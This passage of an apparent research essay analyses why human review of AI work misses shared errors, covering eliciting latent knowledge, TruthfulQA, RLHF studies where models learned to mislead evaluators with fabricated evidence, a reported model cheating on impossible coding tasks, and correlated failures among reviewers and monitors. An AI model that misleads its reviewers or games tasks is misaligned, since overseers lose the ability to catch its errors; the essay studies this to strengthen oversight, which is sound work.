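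This argument is conceptual, and its evidence from current models supports only part of it. Bowkis and colleagues cite false but compelling proofs and Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks. They acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, and people did catch the errors and misbehaviour cited here. These examples show that models produce flawed work on hard tasks, but not that training has made the flaws harder to see.

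### Reporting the truth or predicting the reviewer

In a joint miss, the model doesn't recognise its error. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how training on human verdicts could also produce a model that has the relevant information but leaves it out of its answers.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. To do this well, it has to represent events that the camera doesn't show, such as a thief replacing the diamond with a fake. Developers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the answers, and hope it will also answer correctly in situations too complicated for people to judge.

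At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

Suppose people label 1,000 training cases. If every label is correct, both reporters match all 1,000. If the video misleads them into mislabelling ten cases, the simulator still matches all 1,000 labels, but the translator matches only 990. Training that rewards agreement with the labels will favour the simulator because it reproduces their mistakes. More careful labelling can remove this advantage, but training may still not find the translator when the two are tied. Christiano and colleagues considered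 other ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complexity and computing time, and described cases in which each could fail.

To report how checkable its work is, a model would need to use the simulator to estimate whether the reviewer would notice an error, and the translator to estimate whether there is one. If the model used the simulator for both, it would flag the steps the reviewer already doubts, and the report would add nothing. Even a perfect translator cannot help when the predictor has not detected the theft, because the predictor then has no hidden information to translate.

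### Falsehoods from human writing

A model can pick up people's misconceptions before anyone rates its answers, because it first learns to predict text that people wrote. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. They distinguished two causes of false answers. One is that the model has not learned a task well enough, as when GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812. More training on similar text should reduce such errors. The other is that a falsehood is common in the training text, in which case a model that learns the text better may repeat it more often.

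The results fitted this account. The largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The best model answered truthfully 58 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a person. Larger models did better on questions of the same form that did not involve misconceptions.

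That comparison needs some care because the human figure comes from one participant, who could search the internet. While building the test, Lin and colleagues also removed questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the questions were partly selected for its weaknesses. The models dated from 2021 or earlier, and most had no training on human feedback. Even so, greater skill at imitating human writing does not by itself remove the errors in that writing. A rater who had learned the same falsehood from the same kind of text would then approve an answer that repeated it.

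### Does feedback make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch by comparing models before and after RLHF on reading questions and programming problems. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per reading question to decide whether a model had chosen the right answer, out of two, about a long passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

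The researchers used two reward models for the reading questions, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots' replies. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

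| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points across the three settings, while correctness barely changed. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often. In one example, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, but it passed just 27 percent of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58 percent.

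These figures are not strong evidence of inheritance, because the training was unrealistic. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code. In the reading experiments, it cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received no passages at all, so they could not check the model's answers against them. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

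Chandna and colleagues then repeated the setting that used general preferences, with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it didn't fall as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming experiment, the code had cut short roughly a third of the problems, but nobody has shown how much this affected the result.

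The critique means that Wen and colleagues' figures are poor estimates of how much ordinary RLHF makes errors harder to catch, though it does not dispute that optimising for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The two sets of results are consistent with the harm depending on how well the judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Training for the reward model's approval also improved accuracy when the reward model had access to the evidence, but without that access its approval carried almost no information about accuracy. Human reviewers are in a similar position to a reward model without the evidence when they share a misconception or lack the knowledge to follow a proof.

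### Students that copy only some of their teacher's errors

A model can become more accurate than the teacher that labelled its training data, so it does not always reproduce every mistake in those labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers and found that the student often did better than its teacher, a result known as weak-to-strong generalisation. According to the summary in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a model at the level of GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 recovered a substantial fraction of the gap between them. For example, if the teacher scores 60 percent and the strong model could score 90 percent with correct labels, a student that scores 75 percent has recovered half the gap.

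Later theoretical work has tried to explain which errors the student copies. Several explanations depend on the student being unable to fit the teacher's mistakes, or stopping before it does, and *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites evidence that the student gains more when it disagrees more with its teacher. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that in linear regression, a simple statistical model, the student copies the teacher's errors directly on patterns it learns well and in a much weaker form on patterns it barely learns. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) finds that only the part of a teacher's error that passes to the student matters, so the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. In all these mathematical models, which are much simpler than a chatbot, students tend to lose scattered errors and keep those that form a pattern they can learn.

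Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 cases to train a student and gets 200 wrong. A hundred of these errors are scattered, and the other hundred come from treating every three-dimensional problem as if it were two-dimensional. The student learns the false rule, because it is simple and accounts for many labels, but does not memorise the scattered errors. It therefore gets 900 cases right, compared with the teacher's 800. If the teacher then reviews the student's answers, it will reject the 100 that correct its scattered errors and approve the 100 that both get wrong, so it will catch none of the student's errors.

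In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from learning such systematic errors. Their method adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt, so that the model can associate its rewards with that kind of evaluator. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small Qwen model to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. They gave it 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, along with a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When they then described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong sums, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without descriptions and 47.6 percent for one trained with scrambled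 descriptions. These figures are averages over nine training runs, and the method did not work in three of them.

In another experiment, researchers trained a Llama model on politically slanted articles, each with a description of its slant. When they asked for unbiased writing, an AI grader rated the model even-handed on 64.8 percent of paired prompts, compared with 49.8 percent for a model trained without the descriptions. The original model, which had not seen the slanted articles, scored 82.0 percent, so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop.

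The method is promising for biases people know about. In both experiments, however, the researchers had created the bias themselves and could describe it accurately. In the arithmetic task, rejecting a wrong sum also earned a higher reward than accepting it whenever the reward for accepting was below 1, so some of the training rewarded correct judgments. Reviewers can't write such a description of a misconception they all share, because they don't know it is wrong. Asking for an "ideal evaluator" might still help if the model has learned enough from other sources to recognise the mistake, but Harris and colleagues did not test that.

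### Training on outcomes that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model without relying on human approval by comparing its answer with a known solution or running its code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most direct way to provide feedback on a large scale, because the check determines whether an answer counts as correct, not someone's opinion. If everyone believes a false theorem about even numbers and a model writes a program that relies on it, the program will fail whenever a test includes a counterexample. The failure lowers the reward even if every reviewer would have approved the code.

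Such training changes what the model learns to predict. In the earlier derivation, *q* was the probability that reviewers would approve a step. Now it is the probability that the step passes the check, which is closer to the truth if the check is good. Shapira and colleagues point out that a bias in a reward based on human ratings may accurately reflect what the raters prefer, whereas a bias in a reward from a program meant to check correctness means that someone specified the check badly.

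People still have to decide what to check. Wen and colleagues' programming reward ran real code, but it used only two simple tests, chosen to resemble the ones reviewers would write, so it missed the same kinds of errors they did. Answer keys can also be wrong, as the revisions to FrontierMath showed. Many tasks have no exact check, including most judgments about whether an experiment supports a conclusion. Yang and colleagues note that for those tasks developers use reward models or AI judges, whose scores again only approximate what people want.

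Mathematical proof has the strictest checks because a program can verify every step, but a person still has to write the formal statement to be proved. If that person let W depend on the representation in First Proof's problem 2, the problem would become easier, and a model could earn full reward for a flawless proof of the easier version.

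## Why missed errors teach a model that its work is easy to check

To train a model to write better checkability reports, developers would need labels recording how easily reviewers could check each piece of work. The obvious source is ordinary review, but a review that misses an error often produces the same record as a review of sound work.

### What a review leaves on record

To measure checkability directly, a developer would need to give reviewers work with known errors and count how many they caught. Ordinary review can't provide that count, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. It does provide some substitutes: the errors reviewers caught, the time they spent, their ratings of how hard the work was to check, and whether they agreed. The table gives invented but plausible entries for one step of a proof.

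| | Error caught | Error missed | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Wrong | Checked and correct | Checked and correct |
| Time spent | 25 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Reviewer's rating | Hard to check | Easy to check | Easy to check |
| Second reviewer | Disagrees at first | Agrees | Agrees |

The last two columns are identical, so a model can't learn from these labels to tell a missed error from sound work. The first column is also misleading, because catching an error takes time and can start an argument, even though it is evidence that the step can be checked. A model trained on times or ratings would therefore learn that the step with the caught error was hard to check and the step with the missed error was easy.

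Some missed errors leave useful warnings in the record. A reviewer may spend an hour on a tedious calculation and rate it as hard before wrongly approving it, and both the time and the rating show that the work was hard to check. The record contains no such warning when nothing strikes the reviewer as odd, as happens when the reviewer and the model share a misconception.

A list of caught errors can look thorough and still omit the important ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of language models, discloses mistakes that AI tools made during the research, including a fabricated summary of a code review, a silently altered answer key and an invented quotation. Manual checking caught them all before release. The disclosure is good practice, but it could only include mistakes that somebody had caught. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly points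 out that reports of how much AI-written code has passed human review don't show how closely the reviewers looked or how many defects they missed.

Reviewers' ratings of difficulty depend on their confidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an online experiment in which people who were 100 percent sure of an answer were right 81 percent of the time. If asked to rate those questions, they would probably have called nearly all of them easy, including the 19 percent they got wrong.

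Reviewers who share a misconception will agree on every error it causes, so checking whether they agree won't reveal those errors. Researchers have used agreement between experts to deal with selective labels, a problem that arises when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. In the example in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), staff at a child maltreatment hotline see the outcome of a case only if they decide to screen it in. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed filling such gaps by drawing on cases where experts decide consistently. That is reasonable if experts who agree are usually right.

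Medicine has long had a version of this problem, called verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be biased when only selected patients go on to have the definitive test. A statistician can at least see which patients have no definitive result and try to adjust for the missing data. Missed errors are harder to adjust for because the work containing them is wrongly labeled as correct, so nothing appears to be missing.

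### Two unknown rates behind one recorded rate

The rate of caught errors is the most direct of these labels, but it still doesn't measure checkability by itself, because it equals the true error rate multiplied by checkability, or *r* = *pc*.

If reviewers find errors in 50 of 1,000 steps, there may have been 100 errors, of which they caught half, or 50 errors, of which they caught all. Checkability is 50 percent in the first case, with 50 errors left behind, and 100 percent in the second, with none. Reviewing a million steps would give a more precise estimate of the share of steps with a detected error, here 5 percent, but both explanations would fit it equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because no amount of such data can separate how often errors occur from how often reviewers catch them.

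A model has to bring in an assumption from elsewhere, and its own estimate of its error rate is an obvious candidate. If it estimates that 6 percent of its steps are wrong, it will infer from the 5 percent of steps with recorded errors that reviewers catch five errors in six. If 10 percent are actually wrong, reviewers catch only half. The errors the model doesn't know about therefore make its estimate of *p* too low and its estimate of *c* too high. In this example, it would put the chance of an uncaught error at 1 percent per step, when the true figure is 5 percent.

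Existing methods mostly take the rate of missed errors as given or measure it with an answer key. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proves guarantees for a person who checks a model's answer over several rounds, but anyone applying them must supply a bound on how often a check passes a false claim. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained systems that either classify a case or pass it to an expert, adapting to the expert's strengths. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) shows that the best rule for such a system compares the model's error with the human's error on each case. To train a system this way, developers must know when the expert is wrong. If they use the expert's own verdict as the correct answer, the expert will never appear to be wrong.

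### Animals that surveyors do not see

The same equation applies to ecological surveys. If surveyors visit a pond and hear no toads, the toads may be absent or merely silent. Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014) explain in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous* that raw sightings show where people are likely to detect a species, which may not be where it lives. The sightings estimate the product of occupancy (the share of sites where the species is present) and the probability of detecting it there. Very different levels of occupancy can produce the same sightings, so ecologists can't tell from the sightings alone how far they are from the true occupancy.

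Repeated visits can separate the two rates. In *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002) analysed records from 29 wetlands in Maryland, which volunteers had visited an average of about nine times each. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of the wetlands, or 34 percent. Toads were present at those 10 throughout, so each silent visit there was a miss, and the misses showed how often a visit fails to detect toads that are present. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that toads lived at 49 percent of the wetlands, with a standard error of about 13 points.

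This method works badly if the misses are concentrated at particular sites. Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*, compare two imaginary landscapes. In one, birds occupy half the sites, and every visit to an occupied site has an 80 percent chance of detecting them. In the other, birds occupy 80 percent of the sites, but the chance of detection is close to 1 at many of these and close to 0 at many others, for example where a bird's range only just touches the survey area. Their assumptions imply these results from two visits to each site:

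| | Detected twice | Detected once | Never detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% occupied, even detection | 32% | 16% | 52% |
| 80% occupied, uneven detection | 31% | 18% | 51% |

A basic occupancy model estimates 50 percent for the first landscape, which is right, and 52 percent for the second. Ten visits to each site raise the second estimate only to 64 percent.

Having a second reviewer check a proof helps to estimate how many errors remain unseen if the two reviewers miss errors independently. But an error caused by a misconception they share is like a bird that no surveyor can hear from the survey point. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that when some animals are easier to detect than others, reasonable models can predict almost identical observations from populations of very different sizes.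 Even very large samples can't show which model is right. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture-recapture models* (Link, 2004) added that this problem, which is obvious when some animals have no chance of being detected, persists even if every animal has at least some minimum chance.

Some ecologists have tried to separate the two rates from a single visit by using conditions that affect detection. *Integrated community occupancy models* (2021) concludes that data without repeat visits generally cannot separate them. *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods* (2015) defends single visits, but only for certain mathematical models of detection. Critics had shown that under some other models, the method recovers relative changes in abundance but not absolute numbers.

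Review records can also fail to show how many errors reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers find errors in 3 percent of steps when given ten minutes per step, and in 5 percent of comparable steps when given an hour. The shorter review catches three-fifths as many errors as the longer one, but the longer one may catch all of the errors or only a tenth of them.

Correcting for missed animals also makes the estimate less precise. Other ecologists had argued that ignoring missed animals can be better than correcting for them. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues accepted that the uncorrected estimate is sometimes closer to the truth in a small survey, but replied that researchers cannot tell from the data whether a given survey is one of those cases.

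### A class of work that no reviewer has faulted

The effect of missed errors on a model's checkability reports is clearest for a class of work in which reviewers have never found an error. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 routine calculations and 1,000 steps that extend a two-dimensional result to three dimensions. The reviewers are good at checking calculations, but they all wrongly believe that two-dimensional results always hold in three dimensions.

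| | Routine calculations | Extensions to three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that are wrong | 100 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 90 | 0 |
| Average time per step | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Steps rated easy to check | 60% | 100% |
| True checkability | 90% | 0% |

A model trained to predict the times or the ratings will report that the extensions are the easiest part of its work to check. The reviewers will find this report accurate, because whenever they check an extension, they finish quickly and see nothing wrong. As with training on approval, the model has learned to predict the reviewers' records, which don't show the 200 errors.

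A model that relied only on caught errors would have no better grounds for calling the extensions easy to check. If reviewers find no errors in 1,000 steps, the rate of caught errors is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Reviewers could be catching every error because fewer than 0.3 percent of the steps are wrong, or 20 percent could be wrong with reviewers catching at most 1.5 percent of the errors. Measured checkability is the number of errors caught divided by the number known to exist, so it is undefined here because both numbers are zero. Without other evidence, the model should report that the checkability of this class is unknown.

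If an outside mathematician then found one of the 200 errors, it would be the first real evidence about how checkable this class is, because the reviewers would have missed the only known error. The developer could correct that entry, but the other 999 approvals would remain. Unless someone rechecked those too, the correction would hardly change what the model learned.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that two older AI models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, reviewed manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. With an ordinary prompt, they caught 12 percent of the errors overall, but neither caught any trend reversals, such as a rise reported as a fall. The researchers knew this because they had a list of the errors. Anyone who had only the models' reviews would have found no sign of trend reversals in the manuscripts.

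### How well models predict what people find difficult

A model may know about its overseers from more than their reviews, since its training text includes a great deal of writing by and about people. No study appears to have tested directly whether a model can predict which errors in its own work reviewers will catch. The nearest evidence comes from studies that compare a model's estimates of how hard exam questions are with the results of real test-takers. Exams have better labels than reviews because an answer key can show that people were wrong even when they all gave the same answer.

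Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to estimate the difficulty of more than 4,000 questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The models were shown the correct answers. The researchers compared the estimates with human results using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the questions in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical questions to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. GPT-5 scored 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44.

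Most of the advanced models' estimates were too low, and they matched one another more closely than they matched the human results. One likely reason is that the questions were easy for the models. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70 percent were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

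The estimates also predicted the models' own mistakes poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.56 (0.5 is chance) and 0.67 for GPT-5. Most models were therefore weak at both estimates that a checkability report combines.

In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency to underestimate difficulty in a later model. They asked models to label reading and writing questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5.4 labeled 57 percent of the hard questions easy and fewer than 5 percent hard. The most accurate model was ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers had trained on about 1,000 questions with known difficulty. Its agreement with the real labels was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for the best general-purpose model and 0.20 for GPT-5.4. Training on accurate labels helped more here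 than general ability did, and reviews that miss errors don't provide accurate labels.

More capable models are not always worse at judging difficulty. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 201 of the medical questions that Li and colleagues had used. Its difficulty predictions had a rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.36 for GPT-5 on the full set of 667. On an exam for physician assistants, Claude's correlation was 0.49. These correlations are moderate. Gemma 4 31B, whose rankings were about as accurate, picked the harder of two questions about 64 percent of the time, and more than 80 percent of the time when the difference in difficulty was largest.

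The best results came from simulating people instead of asking for an estimate. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had models answer 631 school mathematics questions as pupils at four levels of ability, mixed in roughly the proportions found in US classrooms. The correlation between the simulated and real shares of pupils who got a question right reached 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Models weaker at mathematics predicted the real shares better than stronger ones did, probably because they could reproduce pupils' mistakes more realistically.

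A model could simulate its reviewers in the same way, but it would not have an official key like the one Acquaye and colleagues used to mark their simulated answers. It could check the simulated reviews only against its own beliefs, so if a simulated reviewer approved an error that the model had not recognised, the model would count the approval as correct.

Exam results also measure difficulty, which is different from checkability. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that a problem's difficulty affected how often AI verifiers recognised a correct solution, but had no consistent relationship with how often they caught a wrong one. If human reviewers are similar, a model could predict difficulty well and still be wrong about which errors people will notice. A model's estimates also need to rank items correctly, and *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) points out that a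 model can have a low average error and still rank exam questions badly. A report that gave every step a checkability of 80 percent might be correct on average, but it would not help a reviewer decide which steps to check.

### What research on human error can add

A model may still know more than its reviewers about where people go wrong. Its training text can include far more research on human error than any reviewer has time to read, and developers can train it further on particular mistakes. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, generated examples of faulty reasoning by matching wrong answers with the misconceptions that would produce them. Models trained on these examples got better at predicting which answer a student with a given misconception would choose, and at inferring the misconception from the answer.

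Knowledge of this kind can outweigh a record with no reported errors. If teachers or researchers had documented that mathematicians too readily extend results from two dimensions to three, a model could report that such steps are hard to check even though no reviewer had ever objected to one. Outside experiments that measure what share of such errors reviewers catch can also supply the missing number in the equation.

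However, the research has to be about similar people doing similar work. A finding about schoolchildren's arithmetic is little help in predicting what a number theorist will overlook. General findings apply more widely but are less specific. If a model knows that people who feel certain are sometimes wrong, it has a reason to discount every rating of "easy", but it can't tell from this which ratings to distrust most.

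A model can't learn about a misconception from research on human error if the researchers share it. To measure how often people accept a false premise, researchers need an answer key that marks the premise as false. If the experts who write the key believe the three-dimensional result holds, they will mark participants who accept it as correct and the few who object as wrong. The study would then report that people are reliable on this point, and a model trained on it would have more reason to call such steps easy to check.

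## How correlated misses are calculated, and why adding reviewers may not help

A checkability report is most useful when it flags errors that the overseer would miss. It adds much less if the two tend to miss the same errors, even if it flags most of the errors in the work. Their miss rates and the overlap between their misses are enough to calculate what share of errors gets past both.

### The joint miss rate

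Consider only the steps that contain an error. Let *a* be the chance that the report is silent about an error, and *b* the chance that the overseer misses it when reviewing without the report. (So *b* is 1 minus the checkability of these errors.) For each error, let *S* be 1 if the report is silent and 0 if it raises a flag, and let *M* be 1 if the overseer misses the error and 0 otherwise. The product *SM* is 1 only in a joint miss, so the joint miss rate is the average of *SM*. By the definition of covariance, this equals

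*ab* + Cov(*S*, *M*).

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability *a* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*a*(1 − *a*)). If *r* now stands for the error correlation, the joint miss rate is therefore

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for two AI models that both accept a false claim.

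Suppose the report is silent about 40 percent of errors and the overseer misses 30 percent. Out of 100 errors:

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, overseer would catch | 42 | 53 | 60 |
| Flagged, overseer would miss | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| Not flagged, overseer catches | 28 | 17 | 10 |
| Joint misses | 12 | 23 | 30 |

The report flags 60 errors in every column, but the number of those errors that the overseer would have missed falls from 18 to 7 to 0.

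Joint misses cannot exceed 30 because the overseer misses only 30 errors. In general, the ceiling is the smaller of *a* and *b*, and the floor is *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative. For example, if a report omits 80 of 100 errors and an overseer misses 70, they must miss at least 50 of the same errors, because 80 + 70 exceeds 100 by 50. In the table, the floor is zero, which would require a correlation of about −0.53. The ceiling corresponds to a correlation of 0.80, which is below 1 because the two miss rates differ.

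The more checkers there are, the more the chance that they all fail together depends on how correlated their failures are. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they always fail in the same cases.

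### Errors that are hard for everyone

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s with N-version programming. In this method, several teams separately write the same program, a computer runs every version on each input, and the majority output is treated as correct. Analyses commonly assumed that programs developed independently would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this does not follow. Imagine the population of all programs that programmers might write for a task, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. Later work calls this the difficulty of the input. If two teams work separately, their programs both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs gives

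average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate under independence, so the excess over that rate is the variance of difficulty. This variance is zero, and the programs fail independently on average, only if all inputs are equally difficult.

The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. In an earlier example, four in five errors were slips, which the overseer missed 5 percent of the time, and one in five was a misremembered theorem, which the overseer missed 90 percent of the time, for an overall miss rate of 22 percent. If a second reviewer has the same strengths and works entirely alone, the share of errors that gets past both is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.9², or 16.4 percent, and nearly all of these are misremembered theorems. If their misses were independent, the share would be 0.22², or 4.8 percent. With ten such reviewers, about 7 percent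 of errors would get past all of them, compared with about one in four million if their misses were independent.

The two reviewers' results are independent on any given error. But an error the first reviewer misses is probably a hard one, so the chance that the second misses it too rises from 22 to 75 percent.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how varying difficulty affects majority votes. In one hypothetical population of programs, each failing on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but seventeen were needed when difficulty varied between inputs. Adding versions can even make the result worse. On an input where 60 percent of programs fail, the majority of three fails 65 percent of the time, and a very large majority vote is almost certain to fail.

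Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with real programs. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

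Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their separate failure rates if they had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together. The true number of shared failures may be higher, because the comparison could not reveal a fault common to all 28 programs.

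Some of the shared faults came from misconceptions. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. About half of all faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested, as one possible explanation, that ordinary testing tends to remove unusual mistakes and leave those that reflect common misunderstandings.

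The programmers all worked on one small problem, and most had little professional experience, so the tenfold excess may not carry over to other work. Even with that excess, redundancy helped on average. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that systems that took a majority vote among three of these programs were on average ten times as reliable as a single program, though some of these systems were less reliable than some of the single programs.

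### Checkers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that every version comes from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate is then

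(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the two methods then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose the second reviewer in the earlier example is replaced by a tool that looks up every cited theorem. It misses only 10 percent of misremembered theorems but 60 percent of slips, so it misses half of all errors, compared with 22 percent for the human reviewer. But only 4.2 percent of errors get past both the first reviewer and the tool (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1), compared with 16.4 percent for two human reviewers. The tool is the better addition, despite missing more errors overall, because it catches most of the misremembered theorems that the first reviewer misses. Dung and Mai similarly think safety research should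 often favour a less reliable technique if its failures overlap less with those of the other techniques.

Negative covariance is hard to find in practice. Littlewood and colleagues reported a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in data from another experiment with planted errors. They called the second case rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

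Choosing more diverse reviewers can also reduce accuracy. In the report-and-overseer example with a correlation of 0.5, reducing the correlation to 0.4 would lower joint misses from 23 to 21. Keeping the correlation at 0.5 and reducing the overseer's miss rate from 30 to 20 percent would lower them to 18. A more independent but less accurate overseer could easily leave more errors undetected.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different developers made little difference to how often two models accepted the same false claim. They had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was almost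 the same, at 8.9 percent across families and 9.8 percent within them. With another type, the correlation was again lower across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly higher.

These results concern cases where one correct verdict is enough to expose an error. Littlewood and colleagues note that when a two-out-of-three majority decides instead, using diverse methods can make the vote less reliable, even when each method is equally reliable on its own.

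### How many votes a panel is worth

If *k* judges have errors of the same size and every pair has correlation *r*, averaging their judgments reduces the variance of the error to (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of a single judge's. Averaging *n* independent judges would reduce it to 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A panel of *k* judges is equivalent to *k* independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated, and to one judge if their errors are perfectly correlated. As the panel grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the judges' errors. If that correlation is 0.4, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent judges.

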